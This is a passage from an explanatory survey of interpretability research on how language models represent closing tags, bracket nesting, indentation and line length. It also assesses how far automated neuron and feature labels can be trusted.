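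*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a harder test: random sequences of four bracket types nested up to 16 deep. At 5,475 positions where a closing bracket came next, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket in 59.5 percent of cases and an opening bracket in 31 percent. Predicting an opening bracket wasn't necessarily a mistake, because one would have been legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the correct one ranked first in 86 percent of cases, against 25 percent by chance. However, always matching the most recent opening bracket, even if it was already closed, would also beat chance comfortably. Each bracket type also has a fixed partner, so the model never had to copy a name.

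### Tag predictions in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied predictions rather than units. They grouped predictions that depend in similar ways on the attention heads of Pythia-14M, a small model with 14 million parameters trained on the Pile. Tags formed many separate groups.

Their measure is called a susceptibility. For one head and one token in its context, it is:

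χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on that token, and L is its average loss over all text. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered versions of the model, sampled close to the trained weights and favouring low loss. The quantity φ is the rise in average loss when only that head's weights differ from the trained ones. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues ran four sampling chains and drew 100 versions from each.

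Roughly speaking, a negative susceptibility means that the prediction depends on the head more than the average prediction does. In a simplified example, suppose that three disturbances of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on a certain `</` by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The difference ℓ − L then rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in step with φ. The covariance is about 0.0067, so the susceptibility is −0.0067. If the loss on some other token rises by only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, the difference falls as φ rises, and the susceptibility is +0.0033. Gordon and colleagues also show that the susceptibility is proportional to the head's response when that token, in that context, gets slightly more weight in the data.

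They computed this for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including code, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. Each token got a list of 32 numbers, one for each component of the model (the paper describes these components as attention heads). They then linked every token to the 45 others with the most similar lists and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. This produced 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

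A cluster is therefore a group of predictions, not neurons. Cluster 217, for example, consists of 204 places in the text where the next token was usually the name in a closing tag. Clusters concern the next token, as output units do, whereas token detectors respond to the current one. A cluster for `</` thus consists of places where `</` was about to appear.

The clusters for HTML and XML cover almost every position in a tag:

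| Next token | Number of clusters |
|---|---|
| `<` | 4 |
| Name in an opening tag, such as `div` | 3 |
| Attribute name, such as `class` or `href` | 2 |
| `="` after an attribute name | 1 |
| `>` at the end of an opening tag | 3 |
| `</` | 2 |
| Name in a closing tag | 1 |
| `>` at the end of a closing tag | 3, of which 2 also cover opening tags |

Gordon and colleagues call this a network of linked clusters because a prediction often depends on earlier tokens. For example, `</` makes sense only after an opening tag, and the name that follows it depends on the name in the opening tag. But they describe the links as something to imagine and don't report any measurement of their strength. The order of the clusters follows from HTML syntax, so it doesn't show that the model passes information from one cluster to the next.

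The clusters seem to reflect more than which token comes next. Separate clusters for `<` and `</` don't show this, because those are different tokens, but two other results suggest it. The same double quotation mark falls into different clusters depending on whether it opens or closes a quotation. And when the researchers replaced the sampled versions of the model with plain random noise around the trained weights, that separation and the clusters for an opening `<` disappeared, leaving a single cluster for `</`. The method found 288 clusters this way.

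Among the clusters for closing tags, the one for tag names is the most interesting, because the name is the part of the tag that the model has to get from earlier text. The researchers checked 30 random members of this cluster, number 217, and judged that 28 fit the theme "Content in HTML closing tags or citations". Several of the 30 are the letter `b` in reference codes such as `[@b18-viruses`, and most of the real closing tags are `</a>`, so the cluster might reflect little more than a short, common token after an opening mark. It also puts `a`, `b`, `td` and `ul` together. If the model tracked nesting, names that it could copy from the previous closing tag might fall into different clusters from names that it had to find further back, but no cluster label in the list makes this distinction. According to the researchers' theory, predictions can end up close together when the model is not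 sensitive to the difference between them. The cluster for the final `>`, number 244, is cleaner, with 29 of 30 on theme, but `>` is much easier to predict.

### The match with features, and larger models

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features and found a match for 259 of the 510 (50.8 percent). No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so they used features from layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M. For up to 30 members of each cluster, they took a window of 60 tokens around the target token. A feature matched if, for at least 80 percent of those members, its activation at the target token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of the window. Nearly all of the matching features met this condition less than 5 percent of the time in other, randomly chosen clusters.

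Both clusters for `</` have a matching feature, but the cluster of closing-tag names doesn't. These matches don't show that the features help the model predict `</`, because the comparison uses each feature's activation at the target token, after the model has seen it. A feature that only detects `</` would therefore match a cluster of `</` predictions and would hardly ever be active in the other clusters.

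To see whether the groups exist only in one tiny model, the researchers also computed susceptibilities for five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the clusters from Pythia-14M, recomputed the links using each larger model, and measured what share of each cluster's links led out of it. This share is close to 1 for random groups of tokens, but it was well below 1 for the clusters in every model. Predictions that are grouped together in the small model therefore tend to stay together in the larger ones, although all six were trained on the same data. When the researchers searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier with more parameters, so the lower number need not mean that larger models have less structure.

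Code blocks have a similar set of linked clusters. There is one for `if (`, three for an opening brace, and several for the whitespace at the start of a line, including one for a four-space indent and another for an eight-space indent. Gordon and colleagues relate these to nesting depth. However, the two indents are different tokens in the Pythia tokenizer, which alone could explain why they have separate clusters. Both clusters are also matched to the same autoencoder feature, number 30019 in layer 2. Because this feature is active on both indents, whether it is active does not distinguish the two depths. Its strength might, but the matching procedure only recorded whether the activation passed a threshold.

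## Which units respond to indentation and line layout?

The label "indentation" can refer to at least three kinds of unit. The first is active on the spaces at the start of a line. The second, a depth unit, would become more active as blocks nest more deeply, regardless of how the programmer indents them. The third is active on text about indentation, such as a style guide or a function that measures it. Public databases list features that seem to respond to leading spaces and others that seem to respond to the topic, but none of the records below establishes that a depth unit exists.

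Llama 3.1 8B has at least two features for leading spaces in layer 11. One is the feature from earlier whose promoted tokens include " Buffett". Neuronpedia also labels it "Code" and lists it as active on 0.052 percent of tokens. It labels the other "code delimiters" and leading-indentation whitespace, and lists it as active on 0.044 percent. Each feature probably covers only some indents, perhaps of certain lengths, because indentation is probably more common than either rate. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that whitespace, mostly newlines and indentation, makes up 13 percent of the tokens in a sample of code under the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 3B, against 3 percent in Wikipedia text. If code made up 5 percent of the text behind Neuronpedia's rates, and half of its whitespace tokens were indentation, then about 0.3 percent of all tokens would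 be indentation, at least six times the rate of either feature.

The Gemma 2 27B feature for "long runs of whitespace" has two other labels on Neuronpedia, one for code snippets and one for whitespace at the beginning of lines. The two whitespace labels describe different behavior. In a plain-text table with columns aligned by spaces, a detector of long runs would be active between the columns, but a detector of indentation would not. Other features in the same layer have labels that plainly conflict. One is labeled both for line-start indentation and for any token containing a digit. Another is labeled both for indentation and for calls to `preventDefault()`, a JavaScript function.

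A feature in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B responds to the topic of indentation. It comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens it promotes most include " indent", "indentLevel" and the Russian word for "level". Its top examples include code that calls a function named `getIndent` and a warning that incorrect indentation causes errors, and its activation usually peaks on the token `Indent`. Its label is more believable than those of the Llama features because the promoted tokens and the examples agree. But a feature like this could help a model write a variable name such as `indentLevel` without being active on any indented line. Gemma 2 2B has a similar feature, which Neuronpedia lists as active on only 0.002 percent of tokens.

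### Whitespace tokens and nesting depth

A line's nesting depth can differ from its number of leading spaces. *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models* (2024) describes how Python's lexer, the program that splits source code into symbols, tracks blocks with a stack of indentation levels. If a line has more leading spaces than the previous one, the lexer opens a new level. If it has fewer, the lexer closes levels until one matches, and reports an error if none does. It ignores indentation inside parentheses. For example, a file with successive indents of 3, 4 and 12 spaces is legal, and the depths are 1, 2 and 3.

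*TokSuite* (2025) distinguishes four ways that tokenizers handle spaces. Some tokenizers shrink every run of whitespace to a single space, which destroys Python's indentation, and some give each space its own token. The others merge spaces into longer tokens, either from a fixed list or by learning common runs from data. *ERNIE-Code* (2022) used a fixed list with runs of one, two and four spaces plus the tab, because programmers indent in different ways. The tokenizer in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) learned 11 tokens for runs of between 3 and 16 spaces, so at least three of the 14 lengths in that range must take more than one token.

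Because of this merging, a unit that detects the eight-space token can look like a depth unit, as in the earlier Python example. A unit could even look like a full depth unit if its activation increased from the four-space token to the eight-space token to the twelve-space token, although it would need only the current token and no information about open blocks. The two Pythia-14M clusters for four-space and eight-space indents are ambiguous in the same way.

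Tokenizers that don't merge spaces create a different confound. They put more tokens at the start of deeper lines, so a unit that tracks position in the line will seem to track depth. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, includes the rank correlation between a line's nesting depth and the number of whitespace tokens in its indent.

The way to separate these possibilities is to write the same program with two spaces, four spaces and tabs. The following table gives ideal activations for three hypothetical units, assuming that eight spaces are one token:

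| Depth | Indent per level | Detector of the eight-space token | Unit that counts leading characters | Depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four spaces | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | two spaces | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | four spaces | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | one tab | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | two spaces | 1 | 8 | 4 |

In a file indented only with four spaces per level, the last two columns rise in exact proportion, so testing on such code can't distinguish the units, however much of it is used. The tab version is the least reliable part of the test because tabs are less common in the Python code that models are trained on. *Compressed code* (2026) found that one model gave a four-space indent about 60 times the probability of a tab. A unit that fails only on tabs might still track depth in more typical code.

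Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same confusion in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to match the predictions of GLM-Z1-9B, which has a different tokenizer, by translating the larger model's probabilities into the smaller model's vocabulary. Where the next token was all whitespace, these probabilities partly reflected how the larger model's tokenizer splits runs of spaces, and the smaller model learned them as preferences about indentation. Block-level indentation errors rose to 84 percent, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49 to 9 percent. The code stayed syntactically valid, so the model was apparently indenting lines to a legal but wrong depth. When they excluded the all-whitespace positions, about 3.5 percent of the aligned positions in code, the model finished with no block-level indentation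 errors. Excluding the same number of other positions, chosen at random, did not prevent the collapse.

### No causal test of indentation depth

No one appears to have published a causal test of a unit that tracks indentation depth in an ordinary transformer, or a study of how such a model chooses the next line's indent. Rai and colleagues mention indentation errors among the known errors of code models but studied parentheses.

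It isn't obvious that a model needs to represent depth for this. Take four lines of Python:

```
for x in xs:
    if x:
        a(x)
    b(x)
```

The second and third lines each follow a colon, so the model must add one level to the previous indent. (One sparsely connected model, described below, has a channel that marks lines ending in a colon.) The fourth line closes a block and has the same indent as the `if` line, so an attention head could copy it from there. The model must somehow choose which line to copy from, but none of these steps requires a count of open blocks.

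Research on brackets suggests that a model can represent nesting depth without relying on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. Probes could read depth from the residual stream, but in the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probes used did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

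Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a reason to be careful with such null results. After removing the direction a probe had used, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it was as accurate as the first because other directions also carried the information. Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time. In a four-layer transformer trained on brackets, removing 32 directions this way reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 83 percent, compared with 4 percent for 32 random directions.

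The two results may not conflict, because the models had different tasks. Jiang's models had to output the depth, so they could hardly avoid using it. Sharma and colleagues' models had to close the right type of bracket, which requires only the matching opening bracket. Choosing an indent is more like the bracket task. A convincing test would remove depth information until a newly trained probe can't recover it, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. It would also check whether the model then chooses wrong indents but still predicts the rest of each line well.

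### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

The closest detailed account of layout tracking in a production model is about line length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text, a format often used for emails, court rulings and source code. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely continuation " aluminum." would add 10. The model should therefore predict a newline, and it does, with probability 0.79, although the input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the line width.

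For a larger test, the researchers removed the newlines from prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. The researchers then searched a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) with 10 million features for those that tracked the number of characters since the last newline.

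Ten features each had an average activation that changed smoothly with the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges became wider further along the line. Two features were active for most counts, so their relative strengths gave the position more precisely than either feature alone. Unlike these features, the line-length cell in the 2015 LSTM had an activation that changed steadily along the whole line.

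The researchers also averaged the residual stream after the early layers for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 percent of the variation between these average vectors, which formed a twisting curve with neighbouring counts next to each other. The ten features point to places along this curve, and adding them up, each weighted by its activation, reproduces it closely. A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985) even though the model stores it along a curve, so a good linear fit is not enough to show that a quantity has a single direction.

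### Why a curve looks like a row of detectors

A simplified version with two dimensions shows how the ranges arise. Suppose the model places each count c on a circle, two degrees further round for every character:

v(c) = (cos 2c°, sin 2c°)

The counts from 1 to 150 then cover most of the circle without overlapping. Now suppose a feature points at the place for 45 characters and is active only where the match exceeds 0.9:

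f(c) = max(0, v(45) · v(c) − 0.9) = max(0, cos(2(c − 45)°) − 0.9)

With a second feature that points at 65 characters, the activations are:

| Characters in the line | Feature pointing at 45 | Feature pointing at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 65 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

The model in this example has only one smoothly varying quantity, the character count, which lies along a curve. Each feature is active on the part of the curve nearest to its direction, so the first feature looks like a detector for lines of 33 to 57 characters, and several features together look like a row of such detectors. If the count lay on a straight line, the activation of a feature of this form could only rise or fall along it, so the feature could not be active only in the middle.

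Gurnee and colleagues describe a curve as a compromise between using a separate dimension for each count and using a single direction for all of them. Separate dimensions would take up 150 dimensions. A single direction would need a very wide range to keep 42 distinguishable from 43 and still reach 150, and the model rescales its activations, which makes large differences in length hard to use. Packing a curve tightly into a few dimensions makes some distant points slightly similar, so a probe for one count responds weakly again at certain other counts. A unit with this pattern could be mistaken for a polysemantic one if examined alone.

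The researchers report finding dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, but they could not tell them apart by the usual method of looking at top examples. The differences became clear only on synthetic text where they knew every count. Their earlier attempts with probes and interventions alone had also made little progress, because they had been probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The ten count features do not all track the count alone. Of three features active at around 20 to 45 characters, one is active at any line width, another responds more to wide lines, and another responds more to lines that are about to end.

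### From the count to a line break

Many attention heads compute the character count in parallel. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the preceding newline, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line. The head's output converts that estimate to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads switch away from the newline at different points. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

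To compare the count with the line width, the model uses what the researchers call boundary heads. The newline at the end of an earlier line carries information about that line's width. A boundary head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. On the circle from before, with a rotation equivalent to five characters, the match between count c and width k is:

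cos(2(c + 5 − k)°)

The head's attention score is highest when five characters are left, at a count of 45 if the width is 50 and at 75 if the width is 80. The head then attends strongly to the newline, and this attention signals that the end of the line is near. If the count c and the width k were each stored along a single direction, the score would be proportional to c × k. At 40 characters, it would be higher for a width of 80 than for a width of 50, although the narrower line is much closer to its end.

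A single boundary head isn't precise enough to tell how many characters are left in the line; the output of one was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different rotations together distinguish all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary classified real positions as newline or not with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The output units for this step include a feature that is active only when the next word would not fit, and it promotes the newline.

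Interventions support the claim that the model uses both the count and the number of characters left. Removing the count's subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers also changed the count directly in the "aluminum" example, by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average vector for another count at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only six dimensions this way was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar experiments on the characters left gave matching results. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, since the researchers set the quantity to chosen values and the prediction changed to match. But they intervened on whole subspaces, so the results don't show how much any one of the ten count features matters. If someone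 removed a single feature, its neighbours on the curve would still carry much of the information.

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which list changes to files, they attend to the delimiter `@@` instead. This suggested that `@@` could disrupt newline prediction elsewhere, and it did when the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction substantially were mostly related to code, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the newline.

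Gurnee and colleagues also found families of features for the row and column in Markdown tables, active on the `|` between cells. In larger tables, the row and column numbers again lay on curves. They did not report on indentation, and their main experiments used prose. If nesting depth also lies on a curve, a search for one unit whose activation grows with depth would miss it. The search would instead find units that peak at depth 2 or 3 and fade on either side, and in a file with one indent style these would look like detectors of particular whitespace tokens. Plotting each unit's average activation against depth, separately for two spaces, four spaces and tabs, would distinguish depth units from whitespace detectors.

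## How far can a label such as "closing tag neuron" be trusted?

Language models generate most labels in public databases from what a few snippets of text appear to have in common. A label may fit those snippets but be wrong about most of the text that activates the unit. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) followed the usual procedure. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and for each of 36,864 features kept the 16 contexts in which it was most active. They then had GPT-5-mini write a short description of each feature. In the prompt, they called the feature a "neuron" and asked for a description beginning with "This neuron captures", which helps explain why so many labels for features mention neurons.

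The prompt also put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and some labels describe these marks as if they had been in the text. One is about interface tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another is about symbols inside `<<>>`. Such a mistake would be hard to notice if a feature's label mentions angle brackets.

### How labels are made and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, the method has three steps:

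1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through the model and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active. GPT-4 reads these, along with the neuron's activations, and writes a short description.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets only the description and some text. It predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description is no help.

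OpenAI, which did the work, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly on this measure, though over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a more demanding score, which puts the simulator's predictions into the model in place of the real activations:

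score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

The change in output is how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The score is 1 if the predicted activations are good enough to leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. Scoring every neuron this way took too much computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

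Even a perfect score of either kind would show only that the label predicts when the neuron is active. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or be part of a sentence counter.

### What the strongest examples hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. On average, the neuron was active on only 64 percent of the examples that fit the label, and only 50 percent of the examples that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labelled for days of the week was inactive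 on a "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these high-scoring labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

High scores can go with wrong labels because the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show the problem with a neuron that responds to "2000" and has a label that also mentions 2001. The same thing could happen with tags. Suppose the label is "closing tags in HTML and XML", but the unit is active only in HTML. The five strongest passages are all HTML, so the label fits them. An XML closing tag would expose the mistake, but if one passage in 1,000 contains one, the chance of finding any among five random passages is

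1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent.

Labels can also be too broad in ways this scoring tends to miss. EleutherAI, a research organisation, discusses a feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" can still score well, although it is wrong about every other "stop". Neuronpedia lists an EleutherAI scoring method that uses examples of weak, medium and strong activations. This should catch more labels that fit only the strongest activations, but the results still depend on which texts were collected.

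*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the concept a neuron seems to represent can depend on the dataset used to examine it. In BERT, an earlier language model, the sentences from one dataset that most strongly activated a neuron often suggested a single, simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. This was partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A unit that looks like a closing-tag detector on web pages could therefore look like something else on legal opinions or chemistry papers.

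Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the causal role that their labels suggest. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For a neuron labelled for years, the prompts could be "The year after 2023 is" and a similar one about a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons carry the concepts in their labels in this way. Some may still contribute, because changing one neuron may not change an answer that depends on many.

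### Two features with tag labels

Neuronpedia has three labels for one feature from a middle layer of Llama 3.1. One is "HTML/XML code". Another describes a detector of HTML and JSX tag syntax that is active on angle brackets and the tag names between them. The third is "code related to functions and methods in programming". A feature that is mostly active in JSX, which mixes tags with JavaScript functions, could get any of these labels depending on the snippets used to label it. This may explain the third label, which seems to contradict the others because HTML has no functions or methods. Testing the feature on plain HTML pages without scripts would help show whether it responds to tags when no functions are present.

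The tokens this feature promotes most don't help to interpret it. They include " climate", " warranties" and " happier", and none has a score above 0.07.

The other feature is from layer 19 of Gemma 2, late in the model. Neuronpedia labels it "HTML or XML closing tags with attributes enclosed in angled brackets", but closing tags don't have attributes in correct markup. In `<a href="x">tea</a>`, the attribute `href` is in the opening tag. The snippets used to write the label probably contained whole elements, with both tags.

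Its most promoted tokens are also unrelated to tags. Three of them, " InputDecoration", " onPostExecute" and " viewDidLoad", are names from toolkits for writing phone apps, and four others are spellings of "physical". The suppressed tokens fit the label a little better, since `<?` and `();?>` both occur in files that mix HTML with the programming language PHP.

How much these lists count against the labels depends on the layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the scores is almost proportional to its activation. Even there, they did not rely on the direct scores alone, because a feature might raise the promoted tokens' scores only slightly at normal activations, or be active only where other features make those tokens very unlikely. They ruled out both possibilities for their examples by removing the features and looking at the predictions.

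The direct scores for a middle layer of a deeper model leave out any effect through later layers, so the odd list for the Llama feature is weak evidence against its tag labels. The Gemma list is somewhat stronger evidence because fewer layers remain. But a feature that detects a completed closing tag need not promote tag names, because the next token is often a line break or ordinary text.

### Why a rare structure needs a very selective unit

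Closing tags are rare in most text, so a unit can be active on nearly all of them and still be active mostly on other things. Suppose that closing tags make up 0.2 percent of tokens, and that a unit is active on 90 percent of those and on 1 percent of all others. In a million tokens:

| | Number of tokens | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| In closing tags | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Elsewhere | 998,000 | 9,980 |

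Only 1,800 of the 11,780 tokens that activate the unit, about 15 percent, are in closing tags. For that share to reach 90 percent, the unit would have to activate on at most about one in 5,000 of the tokens outside closing tags.

The result also depends heavily on the text. In a collection of web pages where 20 percent of tokens belong to closing tags, about 96 percent of the tokens that activate the same unit would belong to closing tags. The unit would look like an excellent detector, although it had not changed.

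The Gemma feature is active on 0.413 percent of tokens. If closing tags made up 0.2 percent of the tokens in the text used to measure this, more than half of the tokens that activate the feature would be outside closing tags, even if the feature were active on every closing tag.

Counting tokens doesn't account for how strongly the unit activates on each one. If the unit in the table has an activation of 10 on closing tags and 0.5 elsewhere, closing tags account for 78 percent of its total activation. Whether this figure or the 15 percent from counting tokens is more informative depends on whether later layers use the weak activity. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations affect the output more, but they say this argument holds fully only for models with one layer. A unit with low precision can still be useful to the model, as the neurons for closing parentheses described below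 show.

Some units are selective enough to pass this test. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. This implies that the feature is more than 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other, compared with a ratio of only 90 for the unit in the table. The share of Arabic is 25 percent where the feature is barely active and 98 percent where its activation is above 5, so a list of top examples would reflect only the higher figure.

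### A fair test for a closing-tag unit

A good test starts with several possible descriptions of the unit and texts on which they disagree. This table shows where four hypothetical units would be active:

| Text | Any angle bracket | The characters `</` | HTML and XML closing tags | Closing tags in any markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `</name>` after `<name>` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `0 < x` in a formula | yes | no | no | no |
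| `"</"` in a Python string | yes | yes | no | no |
| `[/b]` in a forum post | no | no | no | yes |
| `\end{proof}` in LaTeX | no | no | no | yes |

Mismatched tags can help distinguish between two versions of the third description. In `<b>tea</i>`, the last tag has the form of a closing tag but doesn't close anything. A unit that responds to the form would be active on it, while a unit that responds to the end of an element would not. HTML also allows some elements, such as list items, to end without a closing tag, and the second kind of unit should then be active when the next item begins.

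These texts are deliberately unusual, so a test also needs activation statistics from a large sample of ordinary text, at several levels of activation. Bricken and colleagues collected these for a feature that responds to Arabic script, using the characters to decide which tokens were Arabic. A parser could identify closing tags. Bricken and colleagues also found gaps. For example, the feature was inactive on the Arabic word for "the" in several places where a second Arabic feature was active. A unit for closing tags could have similar gaps, perhaps for certain tag names.

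Ablation would then show which predictions depend on the unit. If the loss rises mainly where `</` comes next, the unit helps the model predict when an element closes. If the loss rises on the name after `</`, the unit helps predict the name. If it rises only after the tag is complete, the model may use the unit to record that the element has ended. All three cases need the controls described earlier, random units and behaviours that should not change.

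Steering can distinguish two of these roles more directly. Suppose the model has just read `<b>tea`, and someone raises the unit's activation to its usual level on closing tags. If the unit promotes `</`, the model should close the element at once. If it instead registers that an element has ended, the model should continue as though `</b>` had already appeared, and may never write it.

Bricken and colleagues tried both interventions on the Arabic feature. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop in the same passage. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its highest observed value, and looked at how the continuation changed.

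### Splitting a unit that responds to several things

A unit that fails the test because it responds to several unrelated things may still contain a part that responds to tags. Two methods from 2026 try to separate these parts. NeuronScope gives a neuron several labels, while DUNE splits the unit itself.

In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, then breaks those descriptions into separate conditions, such as "is active on the symbol #". A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording, and each group yields one label. Finally, GPT-4o revises each label up to five times. In each round it writes eight candidates, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

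Liu and colleagues applied this method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The revisions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, to final averages between 0.39 and 0.66. Even the highest, a correlation of 0.66, leaves more than half of the variation in activation unexplained. These numbers compare the method only with the same method without revisions, and Liu and colleagues used only examples to compare it with an earlier labelling method.

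The number of meanings a neuron has is also uncertain. The researchers chose the neurons that were active most often, which may have more meanings than typical ones. And because the program groups descriptions by wording, two descriptions of the same thing can count as two meanings. One Llama neuron got six labels, all about code. One is about the plus signs that mark added lines in version control, two are about comments, two are about faulty or unfinished code, and the last combines symbols such as `#` with missing content between double curly brackets. Those brackets are apparently the researchers' marks for active tokens, so this method has the same problem as the labels for SmolLM2, even after five rounds of revision.

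*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into subunits by dividing up its input weights. A unit that responds to different things usually gets its input from different places for each one. For each strong activation, the method multiplies every input by its weight to measure that input's contribution. It then clusters these lists of contributions and creates one subunit per cluster. If an input matters mainly to one cluster, its weight goes to that cluster's subunit. The subunits share the other weights equally.

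As a simplified example, take a unit with three inputs and weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first input is 1 in HTML, the second is 1 in chemistry texts, and the third is 1 in both. Otherwise they are 0. The HTML subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and ½, and the chemistry subunit gets 0, 3 and ½:

| Text | Original unit | HTML subunit | Chemistry subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

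The subunits always add up to the original unit, so the split doesn't change the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately. However, the subunits are rarely inactive. The HTML subunit is still weakly active on chemistry, and over a large body of text such weak activity can outweigh the rare cases that matter, as in the base-rate example.

Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE mainly for image models but also tried it on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. One unit in Gemma had the label "text describing software development and troubleshooting". DUNE split it into 24 subunits, and the researchers show labels for eight. One is for HTML tags and CSS classes, and others are for the first lines of scripts, the dates in error logs, and the Middle East. Another unit, labelled for chemical processes, split into 19 subunits, including one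 labelled for XML and UTF-8 encoding. These labels were also generated automatically. The examples for the HTML subunit mostly show opening `<div>` tags and give no reason to think that it responds to closing tags in particular.

One test measured whether labels predict activity on new text. Across the layer with these two units, the original units scored 62.1, the subunits 75.9 and the best autoencoders 80.7. When the test counted a unit as active only above a quarter of its maximum, the subunits scored highest, at 85.5. In another test, a language model had to pick out the one passage that didn't belong with four others that activate the unit. The subunits scored 20.8 and the original units 20.3, about what guessing would give. With a much higher threshold for activity, the subunits reached 38.3. Splitting seems to make strong activations easier to describe but helps little with weak ones.

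### Neurons or features?

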